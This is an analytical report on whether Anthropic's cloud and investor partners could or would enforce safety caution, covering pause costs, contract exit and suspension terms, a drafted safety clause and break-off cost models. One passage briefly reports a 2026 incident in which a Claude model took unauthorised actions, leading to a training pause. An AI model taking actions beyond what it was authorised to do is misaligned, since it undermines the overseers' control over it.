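Scarce chips may put more pressure on a developer than either of these. A cloud company decides who gets its next data centre, and Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers may put their own needs first. If a developer cut back its orders to do more safety work, the supplier might promise the space to someone else. The developer would then be worse off for its caution, even if nobody at the cloud company meant to punish it.

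### Partners that build rival models

Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns about 13 percent of it and trains Gemini, which competes with Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX also build their own models. A delay at Anthropic helps some parts of these companies and hurts others:

| The partner's role | If the developer delays a model | If the developer has a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Still collects any contractual minimum, but may get fewer new orders | May lose later orders or, at worst, the customer |
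| Seller | Earns less, unless customers choose another model that it sells | Faces angry customers and perhaps lawsuits |
| Shareholder | Loses if the developer falls behind for good | Loses, perhaps heavily |
| Rival | Gains time | Gains customers, unless the public turns against AI in general |

The last row fits poorly with the view that partners would punish caution, because a company with its own model has good reason to welcome a competitor's delay and use the time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, credited a leap in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The next day, Anthropic announced that it would keep its newest models out of such work for two weeks at a time.

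A cautious developer may therefore have more to fear from being replaced than from being deliberately punished. If the next Claude is late, Microsoft can route more Copilot requests to OpenAI's models or its own, and it may see no reason to switch back when the new Claude arrives.

The conflict of interest also makes a partner's advice hard to trust. If Google urged Anthropic to spend two more months on testing, Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether Google was worried about safety or about Gemini's sales. A competition regulator might also question Google's motive, since one competitor would be pressing another to keep a product off the market. Amodei wrote in September that some ways for developers to coordinate a slowdown were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

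### What a six-week pause costs under minimum spending

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments seem to make a pause very expensive, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Spread evenly over their terms, the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $34.6 billion a year. Over six weeks, Anthropic would owe:

$34.6 billion × 42/365 = $4.0 billion

The payments will vary over time. Anthropic owes the money only as the suppliers deliver capacity, as Sean noted, and much of that capacity does not exist yet, so the bills from these three companies are probably below average for now. Anthropic also has other suppliers. Its commitments of every kind for the year from September 30, 2026, total $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes, or about $8.1 billion for six weeks.

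Either figure greatly overstates the cost of delaying one model, because most of the computers would still be used for other work, including serving customers. Anthropic spent roughly $9 billion on all computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.4 billion went to running its models for customers, which leaves nearly three-quarters for developing models. Kahn puts development spending at $9.7 billion, which would make its share 80 percent, but that figure exceeds the $9 billion total and may include other research costs. With either share, about $3 billion of the $4.0 billion would pay for research and development.

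Pretraining is only part of that. In this first main stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Developers also use computers to test new methods, prepare data, train models further and run the AI agents that now do much of their programming. Anthropic has not said how it divides its computers among these tasks. The third row of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that pretraining takes a quarter of them.

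| What stands idle for six weeks | Cost of the idle machines |
|---|---|
| Everything under the three minimums | $4.0 billion |
| All research and development | About $3 billion |
| Pretraining only, at an assumed quarter of research and development | About $0.75 billion |
| Nothing, because other work fills the machines | Close to zero |

The last row probably comes closest to Anthropic's situation in late 2026. Anthropic was so short of computers in the third quarter that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, or about $2.3 billion every six weeks. Machines freed by a training delay could take over some of the work running on that capacity, which could save money if the chips suited the task and the short-term contracts let Anthropic cut back.

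Slower research could even increase a partner's sales. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI down by moving computers away from research that makes models more capable. In its hypothetical example, the share of computers doing such research falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A cloud company that takes a fee on each sale would earn more if enough customers wanted the extra capacity.

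A supplier guaranteed a minimum payment also has less reason to object to a pause than one paid only for what Anthropic used. The commitments would be a much greater burden on Anthropic in a long halt. If it stopped all research for a year and found no other use for the machines, it would pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $26 billion for idle computers.

The bigger danger of a short delay is falling behind competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

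### Anthropic's decisions of November 30, 2026

Anthropic put some of this to the test eleven days after it went public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws to slow the whole industry and described what Anthropic was already doing alone. Constantin reported three main steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the models' weights better and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.
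- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful requests. Some launches slipped as a result.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei called this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Customers could still buy the existing models, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out.

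The release pause affects partners first, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no new Claude model to offer most of their customers while it lasts. The training delay will affect their sales only once the next generation would otherwise have been ready. Customers will not notice the 14-day wait unless it slows later models.

According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that year after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Its commitments to Google and Amazon were in force when it paused. OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

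#### How the partners responded

Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have commented publicly on the November decisions by December 5. There is also no public sign that any of them withheld computing power, money or sales in response. But five days is a short time, and a partner with a complaint would probably make it privately.

Other investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). That added about $14 billion to the value of Amazon's stake and $13 billion to Google's. The price may have moved for other reasons, and investors may have liked the prospect of laws that would also slow Anthropic's competitors. But the price alone gave shareholders no reason to complain about the delay.

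Google and Microsoft already knew that Amodei wanted to slow down when they bought another $11 billion of Anthropic's shares between them in November, because he had called for it in an essay in September. Karpf noted that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, responded favourably to the essay, but a competitor gives up little by praising a slowdown that would apply to everyone.

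All this is weak evidence that partners tolerate caution, because Anthropic did not slow down much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. The forecasts suggested that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay, putting off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while AI gradually took over that research.

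Anthropic's public offering and the partners' share purchases were also complete before Amodei announced the delay, so nobody could threaten to pull out of them, which would have been a harder test for the company. In September, Karpf (2026) had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI's risks but not concerned enough to delay the offering.

### What Anthropic told investors about pausing alone

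In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed commentary on the October version of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Anthropic added text on AI safety a week later, according to Rijo, so the final prospectus may put these points differently.

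Anthropic had already taken this position earlier in 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, according to PC Gamer. It argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

In each case, Anthropic cited competition from other developers and did not say that Amazon or Google would object to a pause. These documents are good evidence that a developer expects the market to punish caution, but they provide little evidence about whether its partners would. In November, Anthropic went further alone than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus, though only by a few weeks.

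Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

### What partners would lose in an accident

A partner that hurried a developer would risk its own money, through both its legal liability and its shares. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

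Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $172 billion on November 20. Suppose a serious incident would halve their value and a six-week delay would reduce the chance of one by one percentage point. The delay would then be worth roughly $860 million to Amazon as a shareholder. The fees Anthropic pays all its cloud sellers reportedly rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $630 million for every six weeks. Amazon could lose its entire part of that increase and still gain from the delay. But nobody knows how much safer six weeks would make a model. If the delay reduced the chance of an incident by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would be worth less than $9 million.

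Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also published safety frameworks for their own frontier models, so each has employees who understand why a developer might hold a model back. But those employees may not decide how their company treats a model supplier. Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and it offered Sam Altman a job when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

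The clearest case of anyone punishing Anthropic for restraint involves a customer, the US government. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not how fast Anthropic should release one. But the big cloud companies sell to the same government, and they might object to a developer's caution to keep such a large customer, even if they would not otherwise object.

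## What the contracts let a partner do about a safety breach

All three views assume that a partner is free to act against a developer, but a ten-year supply contract may prevent a cloud company from doing so.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse: leaving it (exit), or staying and trying to change it, for example by complaining or voting (voice). Hirschman thought voice carried more weight when the listener knew the speaker could leave, though people who can leave very easily may not bother to speak.

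### Ending the supply of computing power

According to Zinner, Anthropic can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement that covers capacity Microsoft has not delivered.

The suppliers' exit rights are not public. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October prospectus includes financing agreements with Amazon and Google, a chip lease and two office leases, but no cloud computing contract. Anthropic also blacked out parts of the commercial agreements it did publish, such as chip prices. Securities rules allow this only for information that is confidential and not material to investors. A term that let Amazon end its agreement after a safety breach would surely be material, and analysts of the prospectus have not reported one.

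Suppliers can usually end a contract if the customer stops paying or commits another serious breach. A safety breach would count only if the contract obliged the developer to keep its safety promises. Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Policy promises to the public, so unless the supply contract repeats them, Amazon cannot easily claim that Anthropic broke a promise to Amazon.

A supplier could also cut a developer off in breach of contract and pay the damages. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, excludes lost profits in its standard customer agreement (last updated in June 2026) and limits most claims to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. If Anthropic's contract had the same limit and Anthropic spent its contract minimum at an even pace, Amazon would owe at most about $11 billion in damages for a wrongful cutoff. Anthropic probably negotiated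 better protection. Arbitrators can also order a company to keep to its contract, so Amazon could not count on being allowed to pay damages instead.

Even less is known about OpenAI's contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI have announced how long their main arrangements last, but not what would let either leave early.

### SpaceX's ninety-day exit

SpaceX will soon be able to end its agreements with Anthropic without having to show that Anthropic did anything wrong. The agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice. SpaceX could therefore withdraw some of the capacity from about April 2027 and the rest from about June.

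The two companies signed and amended these agreements between May and October 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), and accounts of the exit terms have varied:

- On May 20, SpaceX's own prospectus gave either side the right to leave on 90 days' notice and mentioned no initial period.
- On May 28, Musk described a 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice, according to Reuters. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computers back if computing became very scarce.
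- On June 1, SpaceX amended its prospectus to add an initial period of three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.
- In October, Anthropic gave the dates in 2027.

Outsiders cannot check the wording because SpaceX did not publish the agreements. US companies generally have to file contracts their business substantially depends on. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the regulator's staff asked SpaceX in May what thought it had given to filing this one. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, SpaceX based its case for not filing on the 90-day exit.

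SpaceX could not end the agreements quietly, however, because it would have to tell investors promptly that a material contract had ended. Other developers would then hear of it, which would help SpaceX if it wanted a reputation for punishing safety breaches.

A partner that can leave without giving a reason can also do so for reasons unrelated to safety. In November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if computing became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At full delivery, this would cost Anthropic an extra $3.1 billion to $6.2 billion a month. Musk replied that SpaceX also bears a risk, since it would earn less if computing became cheap and plentiful.

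This is the hold-up problem that Klein and colleagues described. Because of it, if SpaceX gave notice shortly after a safety breach, Anthropic could not be sure whether SpaceX objected to the breach or wanted more rent, and might simply offer more rent.

### Musk's claim to a right to reclaim the computers

When the two companies announced their first agreement in May 2026, Musk gave a reason for withdrawing supply that did concern safety. He wrote on X that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He also reserved a right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

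It is unclear whether any contract contains this right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not include it. Analysts have since reported exit terms from the two companies' prospectuses, but those terms concern notice periods and do not mention harm.

If the right exists, it matters mainly until the initial periods end. After that, SpaceX can leave for any reason, and the right would help only if SpaceX wanted to act in less than 90 days. In December 2026, though, it would be the only known way for SpaceX to take the computers back while Anthropic was paying its bills.

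Nobody has said who would decide what counts as harming humanity. Willison presumed that Musk would, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's company trains a competing model, and three months before the deal he called Anthropic "evil". Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than who was running it, because Musk can change his mind.

"Harm humanity" is also a poor test for a safety breach, because a breach may not cause harm, and a model can cause harm even when there has been no breach.

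Musk also said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before, asking how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and had come away impressed. A supplier needs no contract to ask such questions, and one that asks before signing can refuse to sign if it dislikes the answers.

### Suspension under the standard cloud terms

A cloud company that suspends a developer cuts off service but intends to restore it if the developer fixes the problem. This is much like a boycott, which Hirschman put on the border between exit and voice because boycotters leave but promise to come back if the organisation improves.

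Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish standard terms for ordinary customers. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated their own contracts, but these may add to the standard terms without replacing them. In Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples*, for instance, a spending commitment to AWS is written as an addendum to a main agreement. Parts of the standard terms could therefore still apply to Anthropic.

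| | Forbidden uses closest to a safety breach | When the company may suspend service |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Illegal activity; encouraging violence or other serious harm; violating the security of other people's systems | At once, on notice, for a security risk to anyone, possible legal liability or a serious breach of the agreement, among other grounds |
| Google Cloud | Illegal activity; encouraging violence that can kill or seriously injure; distributing viruses and other destructive code | When a customer breaks the acceptable use policy |
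| Microsoft's online services | Uses that a law or government order prohibits; unauthorised access to other systems; distributing malware | While the customer is violating the acceptable use policy, with notice when reasonable |

The policies of AWS, Google and Microsoft mostly concern what a customer does with the service, and none lists breaking one's own safety framework as a forbidden use. If Anthropic promised to test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then skipped the test and released the model, serving it to paying customers would not obviously be a forbidden use under any of these policies.

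AWS's customer agreement gives it a broader ground, allowing it to suspend a customer whose use it reasonably believes "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". A model that readily helps hackers could pose such a risk. The developer's own framework would be useful evidence, because it records which abilities the developer considered dangerous without safeguards. AWS would have a fairly good case for suspension if a safety breach had left a dangerous model in use, but a weak one if the developer had merely published a safety report late.

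A law could turn more safety breaches into breaches of contract. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. AWS requires customers to obey all laws that apply to their use of its services, so a developer that broke its framework might also break its agreement with AWS. The developer could reply that the California law governs how it develops and releases models, not how it uses AWS's services. AWS would have a stronger case after a court had found a violation, but that might take years.

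#### How severe a suspension can be

Under AWS's standard terms, a customer still owes any fees it incurs during a suspension. If AWS then ends the agreement for cause, the customer loses the 30 days that AWS normally allows for retrieving data. That data could include a developer's model weights, though a careful developer would keep copies elsewhere.

AWS can also end a standard agreement without cause on 30 days' notice, but Anthropic is unlikely to have promised $110 billion on those terms.

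Other clauses put tighter limits on suspension. The Microsoft Cloud Agreement allows it only during a violation or when a customer fails to respond to an infringement claim. A Google clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts* limits an emergency suspension to the minimum extent and duration needed to solve the problem.

The sample AWS clause on spending commitments requires the customer to pay AWS a "Return Amount" if AWS ends the contract for cause. With a term like that, Amazon would lose less by cutting off a developer that had committed an actual breach, but it would also have more reason to invent one, as Williamson's captor did when he valued the hostage.

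### Taking a model off sale

A partner that wants to stop selling a model also has duties to its own customers. AWS promises them at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of a service they use. It may give less notice in an emergency, to avoid harm to itself or its services, or to comply with the law. Amazon might argue that one model among many is not an important function of Bedrock, but a bank that had built its customer service on Claude would probably disagree.

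Amazon would have less trouble refusing to add a new model, because no customer would yet depend on it. Refusing would also address the most likely kind of safety breach, in which a developer releases a new model before finishing its tests. Amazon could keep selling the older Claude models until the tests were done. It is not public whether Amazon has promised Anthropic to offer every new model promptly.

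### Partial sanctions

A partner is less likely to need permission in the contract for a mild sanction than for a severe one. For example, a cloud company has to supply a developer with only the capacity it has promised, and it can decline the next order without giving a reason.

Microsoft could also deliver promised capacity late. It told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned, according to Sean, so a deliberate delay might pass for an ordinary one. Anthropic could cancel the late part of its order and avoid paying for it, but would then go without those chips. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic could also claim damages.

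A disguised delay would not work well as a punishment, though, because the developer has no reason to change its conduct unless it knows that it is being punished and why. If Microsoft explained its reason, it would give Anthropic evidence that the delay was deliberate. A partner that withholds only capacity it does not yet owe can explain its reason freely.

The known conditions on the financing Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic concern revenue and computing capacity, so once Anthropic meets them, neither company could refuse to pay because of a safety breach. Both can still refuse any financing they have not yet promised.

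#### Delaying a launch

The clause that makes OpenAI launch on Azure first may give Microsoft more power to delay OpenAI's products than Microsoft intended. On a literal reading, Microsoft could say it was working on a missing feature and take its time, and OpenAI would have to keep the product off Amazon's cloud in the meantime.

Under Foley's looser reading, Microsoft would not have this power, because OpenAI could go elsewhere as soon as Microsoft was unwilling. Even on the literal reading, a court might find that Microsoft acted in bad faith if it stalled on purpose. The companies wrote the clause to protect Azure's sales, so a judge could doubt that it also entitles Microsoft to enforce OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

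Amazon has no comparable power over Anthropic, as far as is known. If Amazon delayed a new Claude model on Bedrock, customers could get the model from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. Anthropic would still lose some sales, but Amazon would also lose its fees on them.

#### Changing the default model

Microsoft can probably change the default model in Copilot without anyone's consent. Its licence lets it use OpenAI's models through 2032, and no announced term requires it to use them for any particular share of requests. Microsoft could state its reason openly, which makes changing the default a better warning than slow delivery. It could also restore the old default within days of the developer fixing the breach.

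#### A price that rises during a breach

Anthropic has already accepted a graduated penalty in a financial contract. Broadcom has agreed to take notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chip equipment that Anthropic leases. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". The higher rate would add $40 million a year in interest on $1 billion of notes.

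A cloud contract could treat safety in a similar way, by raising the price of computing until the developer completed a missing test. The developer could keep serving its customers, and the supplier would earn more by enforcing the rule. Most other sanctions would cost the supplier money, so the threat of this one would be more credible. But the supplier would profit from finding breaches, so the developer would need protection against false accusations.

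### Board seats, votes and the Deployment Safety Board

A partner that cannot leave has few formal ways to object. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, so Microsoft cannot use its stake of about 25 percent to choose them. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and selling them would not by itself change how Anthropic treats safety.

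Large shareholders may also be able to sue. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI, and Delaware lets shareholders sue over a failure to weigh that purpose if they hold enough shares. The threshold for a listed company is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Amazon and Google are far above it. Such a case would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve of it. A suit could still embarrass Anthropic and might reveal internal documents.

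Microsoft and OpenAI jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. It has been the nearest thing to a safety veto, and it let Microsoft object before customers had a model, when a delay is least disruptive. The companies have published little about how the board settles disagreements, and the announced terms of their 2025 and 2026 agreements give it no role. Its authority also depends on both companies bringing models to it, which Microsoft reportedly failed to do before its early test of GPT-4 in India.

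#### Whether the partners' own safety frameworks apply

Amazon and Microsoft would have firmer grounds to object to a developer's safety breach if they applied their own safety frameworks to every model they sell, but neither has promised to do so. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same month, sets out how Microsoft assesses its own most advanced models.

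Amazon's framework would therefore let it refuse to release a Nova model that lacked a certain safeguard and still sell a Claude model that lacked the same safeguard. Either company could close this gap by announcing that it would not add an outside model to its marketplace until the developer had shown that it had completed the tests it promised. The announcement would not change the company's obligations under existing contracts, but it would warn developers before they signed new ones.

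### A clause that would allow suspension

A contract could make a safety breach a ground for suspension in a few plain sentences. Ordinary suspension clauses already contain some of the necessary protections. An Oracle clause collected by Law Insider, for example, provides for advance notice when practicable and reasonable efforts to restore service. A clause on safety might read:

> Before the developer releases a new frontier model, an independent auditor tells the partner whether the developer has completed every test and installed every safeguard that its published safety framework requires. The two companies choose the auditor together, or an arbitration body chooses if they cannot agree within 30 days. The auditor uses the framework as it stood six months before the release, or the current version if that is stricter. If the developer releases the model without the auditor's confirmation,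 the partner may stop hosting and selling that model after ten days' written notice, but it must go on supplying everything else. The partner restores service within two days of receiving the confirmation. The developer does not pay for capacity that the partner withholds, and its minimum spending commitment falls by the same amount. If an arbitrator finds that the partner had no right to suspend, the partner pays the developer's losses up to an agreed limit.

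The clause gives clear answers in some cases and poor ones in others:

| What happens | What the clause allows |
|---|---|
| The developer skips a promised test and releases the model | Suspension, because the auditor has not confirmed the test |
| The developer deletes the test from its framework a week before release | Suspension, because the older version still counts |
| The developer runs the test carelessly | Depends on how precisely the framework describes the test |
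| The developer uses an untested model only inside the company | Nothing, because it has not released the model |
| The partner wants a higher price, or more sales for its own model | Nothing, if the auditor has confirmed the tests and safeguards |

#### Vagueness

The partner can act when a confirmation is missing, without proving that a model is dangerous. The auditor must still make the harder judgment of whether a safeguard is good enough when the framework only calls for "sufficient" protection.

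The clause could also make frameworks worse by giving developers a reason to make vaguer promises, since a developer could lose a sales channel for breaking a precise one. The six-month rule would only postpone this change. The companies could prevent it by listing a minimum set of tests in the contract, but they would have to update the list as models changed, and the developer would probably bargain over every item.

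Internal use is a serious gap, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can buy it. The clause could also require the auditor's confirmation before internal use, but the partner would have no launch to alert it to a breach, and stopping the model might interrupt the developer's research.

Ten days is a long time if people are using a new model to break into computer systems. AWS's broader right to suspend a customer that endangers others would work better in such an emergency, if Anthropic's contract keeps that right.

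#### Abuse

A partner that builds rival models could use the audits to learn about a developer's methods, so the auditor should report only whether the required steps are complete. The partner could also stall over the choice of auditor to delay a competitor's launch. An arbitration body could settle the dispute after 30 days, but a month's delay matters in this industry. It would be better for the companies to choose the auditor when they sign the contract.

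Governments might try to use a partner's exit rights for purposes other than safety. AWS's standard terms allow it to end an agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be legal orders. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the district court found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights, according to Nolan, although an appeals court later upheld the supply-chain label. If the government had asked AWS to drop Anthropic during that dispute, the standard terms would have allowed AWS to do so, whatever Anthropic's safety record. A developer that agreed to a safety clause would therefore want the contract to allow termination at a government's request only under a binding legal order.

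Even a well-drafted clause would cover only one supplier. If Amazon suspended a Claude model, Anthropic could still sell it through Google and Microsoft unless their contracts contained similar terms. The three could not safely agree to demand such terms, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, but each could ask separately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have contracts that run into the 2030s, so they would have to wait until Anthropic wanted something new. SpaceX could ask sooner, because from early 2027 it can give notice and offer Anthropic a new contract with a safety clause.

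## What it would cost each side to break off

A partner that may drop a developer under its contract still has to find it worthwhile. Suppose a developer has committed a safety breach and ignored its partner's warning. The partner would carry out its threat if:

A + D > P + S + R

The terms on the left are what the partner gains by breaking off, and those on the right are what it loses:

- *A* is avoided harm, such as lawsuits and lost customers. It includes only harm that the break would prevent. If the developer's model went on running elsewhere and caused a disaster there, the partner might not have avoided much.
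- *D* is deterrence, the value to the partner of better conduct later by this developer and by others that hear of the punishment.
- *P* is the profit the partner loses on its sales to the developer.
- *S* is the fall in the value of the partner's shares in the developer.
- *R* is replacement, the cost of putting other models into the partner's own products.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, or $40 billion a year at that pace. The money covers computing power, model development costs and the revenue share, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, pointed out that Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on this business. The split between computing and revenue share isn't public either, so any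 estimate has to assume both the margin and the split.

If $8 billion of the $40 billion is revenue share and the other $32 billion is for computing, then at the reported rate of 20 percent, OpenAI's sales would also be $40 billion a year. If OpenAI left, Microsoft could rent its machines to someone else, but no other customer would replace the revenue share.

Microsoft's cloud business as a whole had a gross margin of 66 percent in the September quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Gross margin is what remains of revenue after the direct cost of providing the service. That cost includes a yearly charge for chips that Microsoft has already bought, which it would still bear if the chips stood idle. An empty data centre saves mainly electricity. So assume that Microsoft loses 80 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it fails to sell, and the whole of each dollar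 of revenue share. If *x* is the share of the freed capacity that Microsoft rents to others at the old price, the profit it loses in a one-year break is:

P = 0.8 × (1 − x) × $32 billion + $8 billion

We also assume that the break lowers OpenAI's value by 10 percent, which would cost Microsoft about $21 billion on its stake. Finally, we assume that replacing OpenAI's models would cost Microsoft $2 billion if it keeps its licence to them and $10 billion if it doesn't.

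| Share of freed capacity rented to others | Lost computing profit | Total cost if the licence survives | Total cost if the licence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25.6 billion | $56.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| 50% | $12.8 billion | $43.8 billion | $51.8 billion |
| 90% | $2.6 billion | $33.6 billion | $41.6 billion |

If a very grave breach gave Microsoft a one in five chance of losing $155 billion (roughly its operating profit for the year to June 2026), and breaking off removed that risk, the avoided harm would be worth $31 billion. Deterrence would add $9 billion, bringing the benefit of breaking off to $40 billion. If Microsoft kept the licence, it would go through with the break only if more than 65 percent of the capacity were rented out, so it would back down at 0 or 50 percent and break off at 90 percent. If it lost the licence, the threshold would rise to 96 percent.

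Microsoft's ability to rent the machines to other customers would change its decision only if the gain from breaking off were between $31 billion and about $57 billion. Below $31 billion, Microsoft would back down even if it could rent out every machine at once, because it would still lose the revenue share and part of its stake, and would have to pay to replace the models. For most breaches, the gain would be far below $31 billion. A breach with a 1% chance of causing the same $155 billion loss would justify spending only about $1.6 billion to avoid it.

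The loss on Microsoft's stake is the most uncertain of these costs. If OpenAI's value fell by only 2 percent, that loss would be about $4 billion, and the total at 90 percent resale would drop to about $17 billion. But a permanent break could cost Microsoft all the revenue share it has yet to receive, up to the reported cap of $38 billion.

A partial sanction would cost far less. If Microsoft withheld a tenth of OpenAI's computing for three months, it would lose $640 million of profit if the machines sat idle, or $64 million if it rented out 90 percent of them. If the news lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, Microsoft would lose another $2.1 billion on its shares. A one in fifty chance of losing $155 billion is an expected loss of $3.1 billion, so even that risk could justify the sanction, provided the sanction persuaded OpenAI to fix the problem.

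### Whether someone else would rent the machines

Azure's revenue in the September quarter was $33.2 billion, up 48 percent in a year, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI's assumed computing bill of $8 billion a quarter would be about 24 percent of that revenue. If OpenAI left, Microsoft would need to find new customers all at once for the capacity it had used.

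Azure's quarterly revenue grew by about $10.8 billion over the year. At that pace, Microsoft would need nearly nine months to add $8 billion in quarterly sales. It would rent out an average of about 63 percent of the freed capacity over the first year, just below the 65 percent at which the example's conclusion reverses.

The real figure is probably higher, because a shortage of machines has been limiting Azure. In July, Microsoft told investors that demand exceeded supply and that the extra capacity it found during the quarter was "quickly monetized". Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed to rising prices in the spot market, where companies rent machines at short notice, and called Azure's infrastructure "pretty fungible". In October, demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had given more machines to customers of Foundry, its service for building software on AI models, and Foundry's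 revenue more than tripled in a year, according to AlphaSense.

The owner of a large block of chips can also find a tenant quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. The site had more capacity than SpaceX needed for its own model, Grok. Anthropic would be an obvious tenant for the machines OpenAI rents from Microsoft. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, an annual rate of $20 billion, which is more than 60 percent of OpenAI's assumed bill. At short-term prices, Microsoft might earn more from Anthropic than it had from OpenAI.

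Some things would slow the resale. Part of Azure's growth came from OpenAI itself, so sales to other customers grew more slowly than Azure as a whole. Few companies can use a data centre that Microsoft arranged for training one very large model, and smaller customers might need different networks or storage. Even so, a 50 percent recovery looks too low for a break in late 2026, and 90 percent is possible if one or two large developers take most of the machines. A 90 percent recovery would be equivalent to leaving all the machines idle for about five weeks and then renting them out at the old price.

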